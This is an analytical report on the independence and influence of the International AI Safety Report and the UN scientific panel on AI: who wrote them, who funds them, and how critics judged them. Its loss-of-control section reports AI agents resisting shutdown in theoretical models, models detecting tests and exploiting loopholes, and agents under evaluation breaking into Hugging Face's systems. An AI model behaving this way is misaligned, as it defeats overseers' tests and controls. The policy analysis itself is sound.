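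In the climate panel, 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and one state can block a decision under the Biological Weapons Convention. No government can delay the AI report in this way, which helps explain how the team published three editions in less than two years. But a government that could not change a text may feel less bound by it.

Only one panel member recorded a dissent in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative, thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on how generative AI affects education, public information and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The tables of contents of the two full editions list no appendix of differing views. Later drafts may have satisfied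 the members, or some may have decided that recording a dissent was not worth the effort.

The panel is more like a group of national representatives than independent scientists. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed 31 members, at least 18 of whom worked for governments, state agencies or international organisations. Japan's member was a Sony executive. The UK also expects members to promote the findings in their own countries, so the panel helps distribute the report as well as review it.

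#### The secretariat and the companies

The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and five at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio serves as scientific adviser. They manage recruitment of writers, collate the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting changes. They also advise Bengio on which writers to choose and how to make the text suitable for officials. As chair, Bengio makes the decisions, but the staff condense comments from 30 countries for him, which gives them some influence over which ones he notices.

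The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a web page about the first full edition, claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This cannot be literally true, because the same page praises the "valuable input" of industry reviewers and says the writers included feedback where needed. The claim is plausible if it means that no company or ministry controlled the text.

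Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence, because they had driven most of the recent advances and his team was already citing their research on the risks. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They know things about their systems that nobody else does and have an interest in how the report describes those systems. The edition lists the companies but not the changes they requested.

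The principles require openness about contributors' interests, but the contributor lists give little beyond names and employers. Occasionally they add a useful detail, such as that one senior adviser contributed before she joined Meta. The European Commission, by contrast, publishes a declaration of interests for each member of its own scientific panel on AI. Practice elsewhere varies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a committee review them.

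### Who wrote the 2026 edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 33 writers and 24 senior advisers, not counting Bengio. The first table sorts these 57 people by the main employer printed beside their names.

| Main employer | Writers | Senior advisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Research institute, think tank or similar | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Government | 1 | 0 | 1 |
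| AI developer or other large company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second table sorts them by the country where that employer is based.

| Employer's country | Writers | Senior advisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Rest of Europe | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Brazil and Chile | 0 | 2 | 2 |
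| None given, or no clear base | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Inria, for example, is a French state research institute, and moving its two contributors to the government row would raise that row from one to three. No reasonable change would alter the general picture that universities supply just over half of the people and outside institutes supply most of the rest.

Institutes matter more to the drafting than one would expect from the totals, because they employ five of the nine people with the title of lead writer, chapter lead or core writer. Three of the others work at universities and one is independent. Organisations in the United States and Britain employ two-thirds of the writers. None of the 52 people whose employer has a clear base works for an organisation in Africa, South Asia or the Middle East. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Saudi Arabia have representatives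 on the panel, who can comment on a text written by people elsewhere.

The writers' employers are good evidence of which surroundings and concerns they are likely to know best, but show very little about their opinions. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton both count as university advisers, but Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while Narayanan doubts that AI is as exceptional as such warnings imply. An employer's name also does not show who funds the work, so two people in different rows may depend on the same donor. A list of contributors does not show who wrote which sentence either.

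Several people who worked on the report also appear in other cases where outside experts advised international bodies. Nicole Wheeler, who helped write all the full editions, was first author of the paper on the Common Mechanism for screening DNA orders. Lucia Velasco, another of the report's writers, has studied scientific assessments for the UN's university. Anders Sandberg, who reviewed the report informally, spoke to delegates in Geneva in 2017. Because the same people contribute to several of these documents, agreement between them may be less independent than it looks, as with Piers Millett's many posts.

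### Loss of control

The best way to look for bias is to compare what the writers said about a disputed risk with the evidence they had. Loss of control is one of the most disputed risks. The interim report defined it as future situations in which "society can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if those agents are clearly causing harm. An agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little human help.

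The May 2024 report described broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because they were not capable enough. Experts disagreed about later systems. Some considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. There was no accepted method for estimating its probability.

Most of the evidence at that time was theoretical. In mathematical models, many idealised agents with a goal and good planning skills resist interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps them reach the goal. The report noted that most of these models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. In a few case studies, AI systems had also learned to create false beliefs in others because it was useful.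 The report added that even an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

This was a balanced account, and Computer Weekly made the experts' disagreement the main point of its coverage. However, the writers were less clear about one source. They noted that "some leading researchers" had emphasised loss of control, and cited a paper on managing AI risks. Its first author was Bengio, and its other authors included the report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, and several senior advisers. A chair can hardly avoid citing himself in a report on his own field, and the section also cited sceptics, but readers had to check the references to learn that the chair was one of these researchers.

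The February 2026 report drew on more observations of real systems. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year before. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. This weakened the reassurance of 2024, which depended on the systems' limited abilities, because developers can only know that an ability is limited if they can measure it.

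The section on biological weapons changed for a similar reason. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. The tests did not prove that the models would help, and neither did the trial by Hong and colleagues, published in the same month as the second edition.

Stronger evidence on loss of control came a few months after the second edition, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside the laboratory. In October the European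 Commission's panel held a special meeting that covered such incidents.

The definition of loss of control had changed, as had the evidence. The UN panel uses the term when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This is a lower bar than the older definition, which required that society as a whole be unable to constrain the system. A breach that engineers eventually halt is much closer to the newer definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but nobody could now describe the problem mainly through mathematical models, as the writers did in 2024.

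### Criticisms and replies

The most careful early criticism came from people who wanted the project to continue. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford's Martin School held a workshop on its future. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on that discussion in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, which called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. They also noted that it left out systems such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people, and that it discussed only risks, although many governments care at least as much about benefits. Few countries took part, and most were rich. The report used only published work, with no way to take in secret or commercial data or public comments.

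Pouget and colleagues accepted that such compromises were inevitable in a new and urgent project with a one-year mandate. Bengio's team broadened the review to include companies and more civil society groups, and the 2025 edition had separate sections on the environment, privacy, copyright and the concentration of AI research in a few countries. But in 2026 the team narrowed the scope again, to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN's new panel. Narrowing the scope was a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it moved the report further from what Seoighe had requested.

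Pouget and colleagues also objected that Britain had set the procedures "unilaterally" and given the chair full editorial control. The British government says that the chair and the panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts may be right. Britain announced the panel and published the principles on the same day, so the members probably had little part in writing them but could have accepted them afterwards.

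Bengio has said that Britain agreed to complete independence for the scientists, and nobody has shown that it interfered. But the project depends on one government for its secretariat. Britain promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable international home for it, and a February 2026 release from the chair's office still placed it in the UK AI Security Institute. If a future British government withdrew its support, the project would quickly need a new host.

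In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had offered no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). A government that disagrees may wonder whether he can chair a neutral review. He also directs the science at LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and the report lists that affiliation.

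The usual reply is that the report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it made none "as requested", so this was a condition of the job. In Pielke's terms, this condition lets Bengio act as a science arbiter in the report and as an open advocate, not a stealth one, elsewhere.

The rule does not remove judgement from the text, because choosing which risks to cover directs officials' attention. The interim report's conclusion also came close to a recommendation when it found "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. The loss-of-control section is a better defence of Bengio than the rule. Although he had the power to settle every dispute over wording, he published a text that described the risk as highly contentious and the danger from existing systems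 as negligible.

### What governments did with the report

Reports that 30 countries "backed" an edition can mislead, because a government that nominates a panel member agrees to take part, not to accept the findings. Each edition states that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The 2026 edition's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is also easy to misread, because it covers 29 countries and three organisations.

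The United States was the missing country. An official from its Commerce Department sat on the panel for the first two editions, and another was still listed in July 2025. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. It gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether it disliked the content or was withdrawing from international agreements, as it was in other fields. The report was published anyway, but the absence matters because most leading AI developers are American. China took part in all three editions.

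Ministers have used the report to introduce their summits. A British minister wrote a foreword to every edition, alongside a minister from the country hosting the next summit: South Korea, then France, then India. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to stress fair access to computing power and data, which is much closer to his government's priorities than to the report's main subject.

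There is less evidence that summits acted on the findings. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that after the Paris meeting in February 2025, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the meeting should at least have addressed the security concerns in the report. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), published just before that meeting, counted the report itself among the summits' early achievements. Bengio and a member of his secretariat helped write that paper. Publishing the report on time was an achievement, but it does not show that governments used the findings.

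There is also no clear evidence that any law or policy is based on the report. The British government has good reason to advertise the report's effects, but it named no such law on its page about the 2025 edition, which it last updated within weeks of publication. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the second edition and names the Australians who contributed, which suggests that officials have read it. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements, but they do not claim credit for this. Because the report makes no recommendations that legislators could adopt, any influence on a law would be hard to trace.

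### Dividing the task with the United Nations

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper while governments were negotiating over a UN scientific panel. They argued that no single organisation could produce an assessment that was fast, technically deep, broad in scope and acceptable to every state. A narrow report would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, while a broad one would take longer and give governments more to argue about. Relying on peer-reviewed research would leave out much of the latest work, and relying on companies' data would bring in their commercial interests.

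They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would publish a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved, as they are in the climate panel. Negotiating this report would itself be useful because the officials who worked through the evidence would meet again in other talks. Independent scientists would write the second report every year and cover only the risks of advanced AI.

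They considered three hosts for the annual report. The network of national AI safety institutes was a natural successor to the British project but had an uncertain future. The OECD had done similar work well, but its membership is limited. The International Science Council was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. Alternatively, the UN could take on both reports, but this might make the annual one slower, less focused and less independent. They wanted the British-led process to continue until another host was ready.

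Some of these authors had a stake in that advice. Kwan Yee Ng had helped write the interim report, and Scott Singer later joined the writers of the second edition. Anyone can still assess their reasons, and events in the first half of 2026 matched much of their proposal. Bengio's team produced a narrow annual report and left the wider subjects to the UN, but none of the three possible hosts had taken over from Britain.

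Pouget and colleagues wanted the independent report and the UN process to coordinate through joint events, observers and perhaps shared advisers or staff. They warned that too close a connection could slow the report and make the UN process less inclusive. Bengio, who chaired all three editions of the report, now also co-chairs the UN panel, which is a closer connection than most of those they suggested.

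## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess both the benefits and the risks of AI. Its 40 members, including Bengio as one of two co-chairs, finished a first report about three months after they first met. Several outside institutes tried to influence the panel's design, and researchers at one of them have since criticised how the panel protects its independence.

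### From a roadmap to a resolution

In his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* of June 2020, Guterres announced that he would set up an advisory body on AI. The Future of Life Institute was the civil society "co-champion" of the recommendation on AI, alongside the governments of France and Finland, and helped lead the discussions on how to carry it out. The advisory body did not start work until October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT.

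The High-level Advisory Body on AI was a temporary group of specialists from government, business, universities and civil society. One of its two co-chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led the body's research, writes in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that governments put both ideas into the Global Digital Compact, and that Costa Rica and Spain then led an "arduous" negotiation over the details.

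The Advisory Body's advice has a clearer connection to the panel's creation than any other outside advice. But its final report came out only days before the General Assembly adopted the Compact in September 2024, when governments had already negotiated most of the wording. Any influence it had on them must have come mainly through its earlier work and its members' contacts.

Costa Rica and Spain consulted governments in January and February 2025 and outside groups on 18 February, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The first full draft, dated 19 March, proposed an Expert Committee of 20 people appointed by the Secretary-General and an Advisory Committee of 40 elected by the General Assembly, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital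 policy. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a later version, which added a "Plenary on AI" where states would discuss the panel's work twice a year.

The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), was adopted by consensus on 26 August. It creates a single panel of 40 people, without the two committees or the plenary. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular themes. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel may not deal with military uses of AI. The resolution also creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others at which the panel presents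 its report.

### The vote, the members and the first report

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The resolution excluded UN staff and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or with the same employer. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

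The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly had just filled two other posts without one. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The vote was only on the members, since the Assembly had passed the resolution creating the panel without a vote six months earlier. Under a consensus rule like that of the Biological Weapons Convention, the American objection alone could have stopped the appointments.

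Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before publishing their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

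Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first full session of the Global Dialogue. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, whose results are summaries by its co-chairs and contributions to later UN reviews. The next session, in New York in 2027, could produce a firmer result, because its co-chairs are to negotiate "common understandings" among governments on priorities for governing AI.

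The panel includes many more people from developing countries than the group that wrote the International AI Safety Report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists people who work in Uganda, South Africa, India and Brazil, among other places. But the members' workplaces are less evenly distributed than their nationalities. The members from Senegal, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis work at universities in the United States, Nigeria's member works in Canada, and Egypt's works in Switzerland. They may know conditions at home very well, but the resolution's rule on nationality does not ensure that the panel hears from people who do research there.

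### Two submissions and the final text

Oxford's Martin School AI Governance Initiative, which had also helped run the 2024 workshop on the future of the International AI Safety Report, published detailed advice on the panel's design. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) responded to the zero draft in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* and tried to combine scientific rigour with political support. The table compares their main recommendations with the resolution that governments adopted four months later.

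| Oxford recommendation | Final resolution | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cover opportunities as well as risks | Covers opportunities, risks and impacts | Yes |
| A council of 40 states to approve the experts and the annual report | No such council, and no provision for states to approve the report | No |
| An expert committee of 15 to 20 people without current ties to industry or government | 40 members, who must disclose such ties but may have them | No |
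| Open nominations, a list from the Secretary-General and approval by states | An open call, a list from the Secretary-General and appointment by the General Assembly | Yes |
| Four permanent working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development | Working groups "as needed" | No |
| The British AI Security Institute as vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks | Not mentioned | No |
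| Separate advisory councils for industry and civil society | The panel may consult outside experts informally | No |
| Reports from each working group twice a year, and extra reports on urgent subjects | One annual report, and thematic briefs where the panel thinks them necessary | Partly |
| An annual report timed for the Global Dialogue | The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue | Yes |
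| A right for states to add dissenting footnotes, or to change the text by a two-thirds vote | Not mentioned | No |
| Reports that include every credible position | No rule on how to handle disagreement | No |

The three full matches are weak evidence of influence. Governments had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact that the panel would assess opportunities and risks, and the zero draft already included open nominations and a presentation to the Dialogue. Only state approval of the experts went further than that draft, and developing countries were also pressing for a larger role in nominations. The Oxford paper's most distinctive idea, a council of states with power over the report, was not adopted.

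Morse and colleagues thank a Kevin Kohler for his comments, and someone of that name later joined the panel's drafting staff. If they are the same person, he could have brought the Oxford ideas with him, but the resolution had already fixed the panel's structure.

The second submission came from Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which is linked to an American group that campaigns for lower taxes. *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role in AI* (Nabil, 2025) presents his own views rather than the foundation's. He wanted the panel to inform governments without prescribing policy, to form temporary working groups and to take nominations from anyone. He thought the Dialogue should be a place for discussion, held alongside existing UN meetings, and should not aim to produce binding rules. The resolution is broadly consistent with all of these recommendations.

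The resolution did not follow some of Nabil's other recommendations. He wanted merit to come before regional representation, but the resolution lists geographical and gender balance alongside expertise. He asked that the panel be required to publish divergent views and suggested creating a small AI office, but the resolution does neither. He also warned against duplicating the work of bodies such as the OECD. The resolution does not prohibit this, though the panel later said it would not duplicate others' work.

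Nabil's submission therefore matches the resolution better than the Oxford paper does, but this is weak evidence that a taxpayers' foundation has more influence at the UN than Oxford, because advisers who recommend what negotiators are likely to do anyway will tend to look successful. Nabil asked for modest things that many governments already wanted. The climate panel has long described its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and the Compact had already placed the Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings.

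The panel's choice of subjects is an equally weak test. Its preliminary report covers seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. The report includes all four subjects that Oxford proposed for working groups, but any broad report on AI would almost have to cover them. Nabil did not propose a list of subjects.

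Many others were advising the negotiators at the same time. The International Chamber of Commerce welcomed the proposed committee of 20 because it was small enough to move quickly (ICC, 2025). The final panel was twice that size. Campaigners who had followed the talks on the Compact sent comments in the *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). To show that one submission changed the text, someone would need to trace wording that first appeared in that submission to a state's proposal and then to a draft. Testimony from a negotiator would also help.

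Outside groups also tried to influence the choice of members. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, endorsed five candidates, and none of them got a place. There were 40 places for more than 2,600 applicants, so five applicants picked at random would all have missed out more than 90% of the time, and the result does not show that the UN ignored the group.

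### Independence from governments and companies

The hardest part of the negotiation was deciding how close governments should be to the panel. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, gives an inside account in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for governments to influence the panel.

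Both positions were reasonable. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the developing countries were concerned about the panel's legitimacy. The rich countries were concerned about its credibility, because a government with a say in the panel's work could suppress an unwelcome finding. Oweke notes that the climate panel's line-by-line approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

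Rich countries got most of what they wanted. According to the panel's FAQ, its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". States still appoint the members and give the co-chairs their views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. The review may give governments more leverage than these meetings, because a panel that hopes to continue has a reason not to offend too many of them.

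Governments agreed much more readily that large technology companies should not influence the panel. Yet Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for American technology companies or their subsidiaries. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce as well as a professor at Stanford.

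This count leaves out other commercial ties. Román Orús co-founded the company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business before moving to a research laboratory. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said Neznamov managed a leading state-owned bank. The panel's list describes him as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, so the delegate seems to have exaggerated his job, but he does work for a state-owned bank.

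Four people cannot outvote the other 36, but they could still have considerable influence over a technical passage that few others felt able to judge. The preliminary report does not list who drafted each section, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company's employee wrote about that company's products.

### The critique from Umeå

A week after the panel's preliminary report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. They objected that the public had to take the panel's independence and its members' integrity on trust. They did not accuse the panel of capture or doubt its members' integrity.

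They disclosed that Dignum had sat on the High-level Advisory Body that recommended creating the panel, and that the AI Policy Lab receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press disclosed that it had received money from the Omidyar Network, which also supports the panel through its fund. The article does not mention that the lab had advised the UN on the panel's design in its *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (2025). The submission was public and does not make the criticism wrong, but readers would have benefited from knowing about it.

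#### The secretariat

One of their objections concerns the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat and has its own policy mandate. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted this office in charge because UN bodies compete for roles in AI and for shrinking donor funds. The resolution therefore asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system. The office still leads the secretariat, though staff from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, served as rapporteurs for the report.

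The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a safeguard that the Umeå researchers do not discuss. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and they answered to the panel, not the UN office, on questions of content. This separation is sensible, but the staff still had to share their work with the rest of the secretariat.

Some passages in the report suit the UN's interests. The panel assumes that the UN is the leading global forum for such risks. It calls a "United Nations-based platform" a promising place for talks between AI developers and governments, and suggests that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. A reader cannot rule out the secretariat's influence on these passages without seeing the earlier drafts, though the members may well have reached these views themselves, since people who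 apply to join a UN panel probably think well of the UN.

#### The donors

The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial and in-kind support. It does not say how much each gave, on what conditions, or whether the support was in money or in kind. The resolution asked for voluntary contributions to be "made public". A list of names arguably meets that requirement, but it does not show whether the panel could survive the loss of one donor. Spain also helped lead the negotiations and offered to host the first in-person meeting. This looks more like enthusiasm than a plan to control the findings, though outsiders could judge better if they knew how much Spain contributed.

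#### Evidence from developers

The Umeå researchers also found that the panel relies on companies and organisations close to them for many of its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that companies design most of the methods for testing their own models' safety. The report's section on AI and hacking, for example, draws on Anthropic's own account of its Mythos model.

This criticism is partly right, since the panel could have marked which results came from AI developers. But its estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models, and many of the panel's charts use data from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that its security fixes rose from 20–30 a month to 423 after it began using advanced models. Mozilla had to repair those faults itself,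 so this evidence does not depend only on the AI developer's word.

### Who sees the declarations

The resolution requires every candidate to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence, and members must keep this information up to date. As UN "experts on mission", members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These duties are demanding on paper, but nobody outside the panel can see how it applies them.

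The comparison below combines the resolution and the panel's report with the Umeå researchers' brief description of practice at the other three organisations.

| Body | How experts declare interests | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | On an individual form | Each expert's form, in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Before meetings and reports | Members' interests, disclosed ahead of the meeting or report |
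| Climate panel (IPCC) | In confidence, to a standing committee that reviews the declarations | No individual declarations |
| UN panel on AI | With the nomination, and throughout the term | No individual declarations in the preliminary report |

The resolution on the AI panel does not create a review committee like the climate panel's or specify what should happen when a member's interests conflict with their work. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity chose another compromise for their expert groups, allowing outsiders to request members' declarations of interest.

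The European Union (2025) set a stricter rule for its own scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of any company that provides AI systems. Morse and colleagues had recommended something similar for the UN's main expert committee. Such a rule would have kept the four company employees off the UN panel. It would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude people with inside knowledge of the technology.

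The Umeå researchers preferred published, itemised declarations of interests and a committee with the power to make members step aside. They also asked the panel to publish its methods, records of its deliberations and competing views where members disagree. They wanted donors to pay into a common pool so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work. Publishing every interest might discourage some good scientists from applying, but the medicines agency shows that a large public body can do it.

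#### What has changed since July

The panel is not known to have answered these critics or published rules of procedure between July and early December 2026. It may have adopted rules privately, so the lack of a public text is only weak evidence that none exist. Before the critics raised the issue, the British delegate had urged the members, on the day the General Assembly appointed them, to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided.

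Governments may be partly to blame for the delay. Oweke writes that they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. A meeting of all member states sets the climate panel's procedures, whereas the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own while also producing reports.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its September brief on loss of control as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Releasing it quickly made sense after a serious incident that summer. But Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so outsiders have even more reason to ask who checks them.

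### Does catastrophic risk dominate the report?

The Umeå researchers wrote that the report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They thought these priorities resembled the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members.

The panel's report does not support the first part of this claim very well. Only two of its eight general findings, on measuring AI's abilities and on AI agents, deal mainly with dangerous capabilities and the control of advanced systems. The other six concern the concentration of AI in a few companies, unequal access and language coverage, countries' capacity to influence AI, the conditions that make it useful, misinformation, and human rights. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice in the main text.

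The seven domains show a similar balance. Loss of control comes up in the security chapter, alongside energy use and electronic waste. Two whole chapters cover human rights, culture and children, including sexual deepfakes, chatbots linked to suicides and the poor performance of AI in most languages. In one example, a machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". The critics wanted the panel to take present-day harms like these seriously.

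They have a better case about how the panel presented its work. Bengio warned in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) press release that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa spoke of risks "to our species". Many officials will read only the release or the executive summary and miss the passage on Tigrinya. The first thematic brief was also about loss of control, although a real incident had made that subject urgent. The second covered countries' capacity to benefit from AI, according to the UN innovation network UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. China had asked the panel to make this a core issue.

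The second part of the charge, about members' research agendas, is better supported, but it applies to other subjects as well as catastrophic risk. The report's estimate that more than 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI comes from a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, a panel member. An explanation of why chatbots write fluently but not always truthfully comes from an article by another member, Bernhard Schölkopf. The report also gives considerable space to children's rights online, on which Sonia Livingstone is an authority, and to disinformation, which Ressa has campaigned against.

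Specialists naturally write about what they know, and the UN chose them for that knowledge. A panel with different members would probably have produced different priorities, so the critics are right to ask how the panel selected and ranked its subjects. After the General Assembly created the panel but before it began work, Fournier-Tombs also called for a systematic method that the panel could repeat every year, so that governments could tell whether risks were rising or falling.

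The critics also complained that the panel treated existing laws and agreements as inadequate instead of building on them. The panel calls current governance fragmented and says few instruments measure their effects. But it also says most of the instruments governments need already exist, and it cites the European Union's coming duty to report serious AI incidents. Its main fault here is brevity, since it counts more than 40 types of instrument but examines few of them closely.

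Salvaggio (2026) raises a different objection in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He argues that the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" hides the people who design and train the systems, and that governments may copy the omission into policy. He concedes that the report elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. The panel also says that private firms make many of the important decisions about training and safeguards. The definition could mislead if quoted alone, but a reader of the whole report would understand that people are responsible for how AI is made.

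The panel has struggled to follow the rule against prescribing policy. It writes that AI agents are "a step change that demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. Both statements may be correct, but they go beyond describing evidence. The interim International AI Safety Report, produced under the same chair, had a similar problem.

### Bengio's two chairs

The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, while the UN panel's members elected him as their co-chair. He has the final say on the report's wording, but on the UN panel he shares the chair with Ressa, and all 40 members are collectively responsible for the text.

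There are good reasons for one person to hold both posts. Bengio knows what the other report already covers, so he can help the panel avoid repeating it. The panel had only about three months to write its first report, so a recent survey of the same research must have been useful.

The panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report at least seven times and lists it twice in its references, as two separate works. The panel also cites the report for the "evidence dilemma", the panel's term for the problem that governments may have to act on AI before they have proof of its dangers. Citing a thorough review is normal, but a warning that appears in both documents should not count as two independent judgements.

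The panel could reduce this problem by marking the findings it takes from the earlier report and asking members who did not work on that report to check them. Bengio also sits on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, so a second opinion from that board might not be fully independent.

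## Who pays the institutes, and what the advised bodies rely on

Several of these cases involve the same experts and the same funders. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported gene drives against malaria, early work on mirror life, and institutes that advise the UN on existential risk and AI. This raises the question of how well the institutes could manage without their main funders, and how well international bodies could manage without the institutes.

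### The main funders

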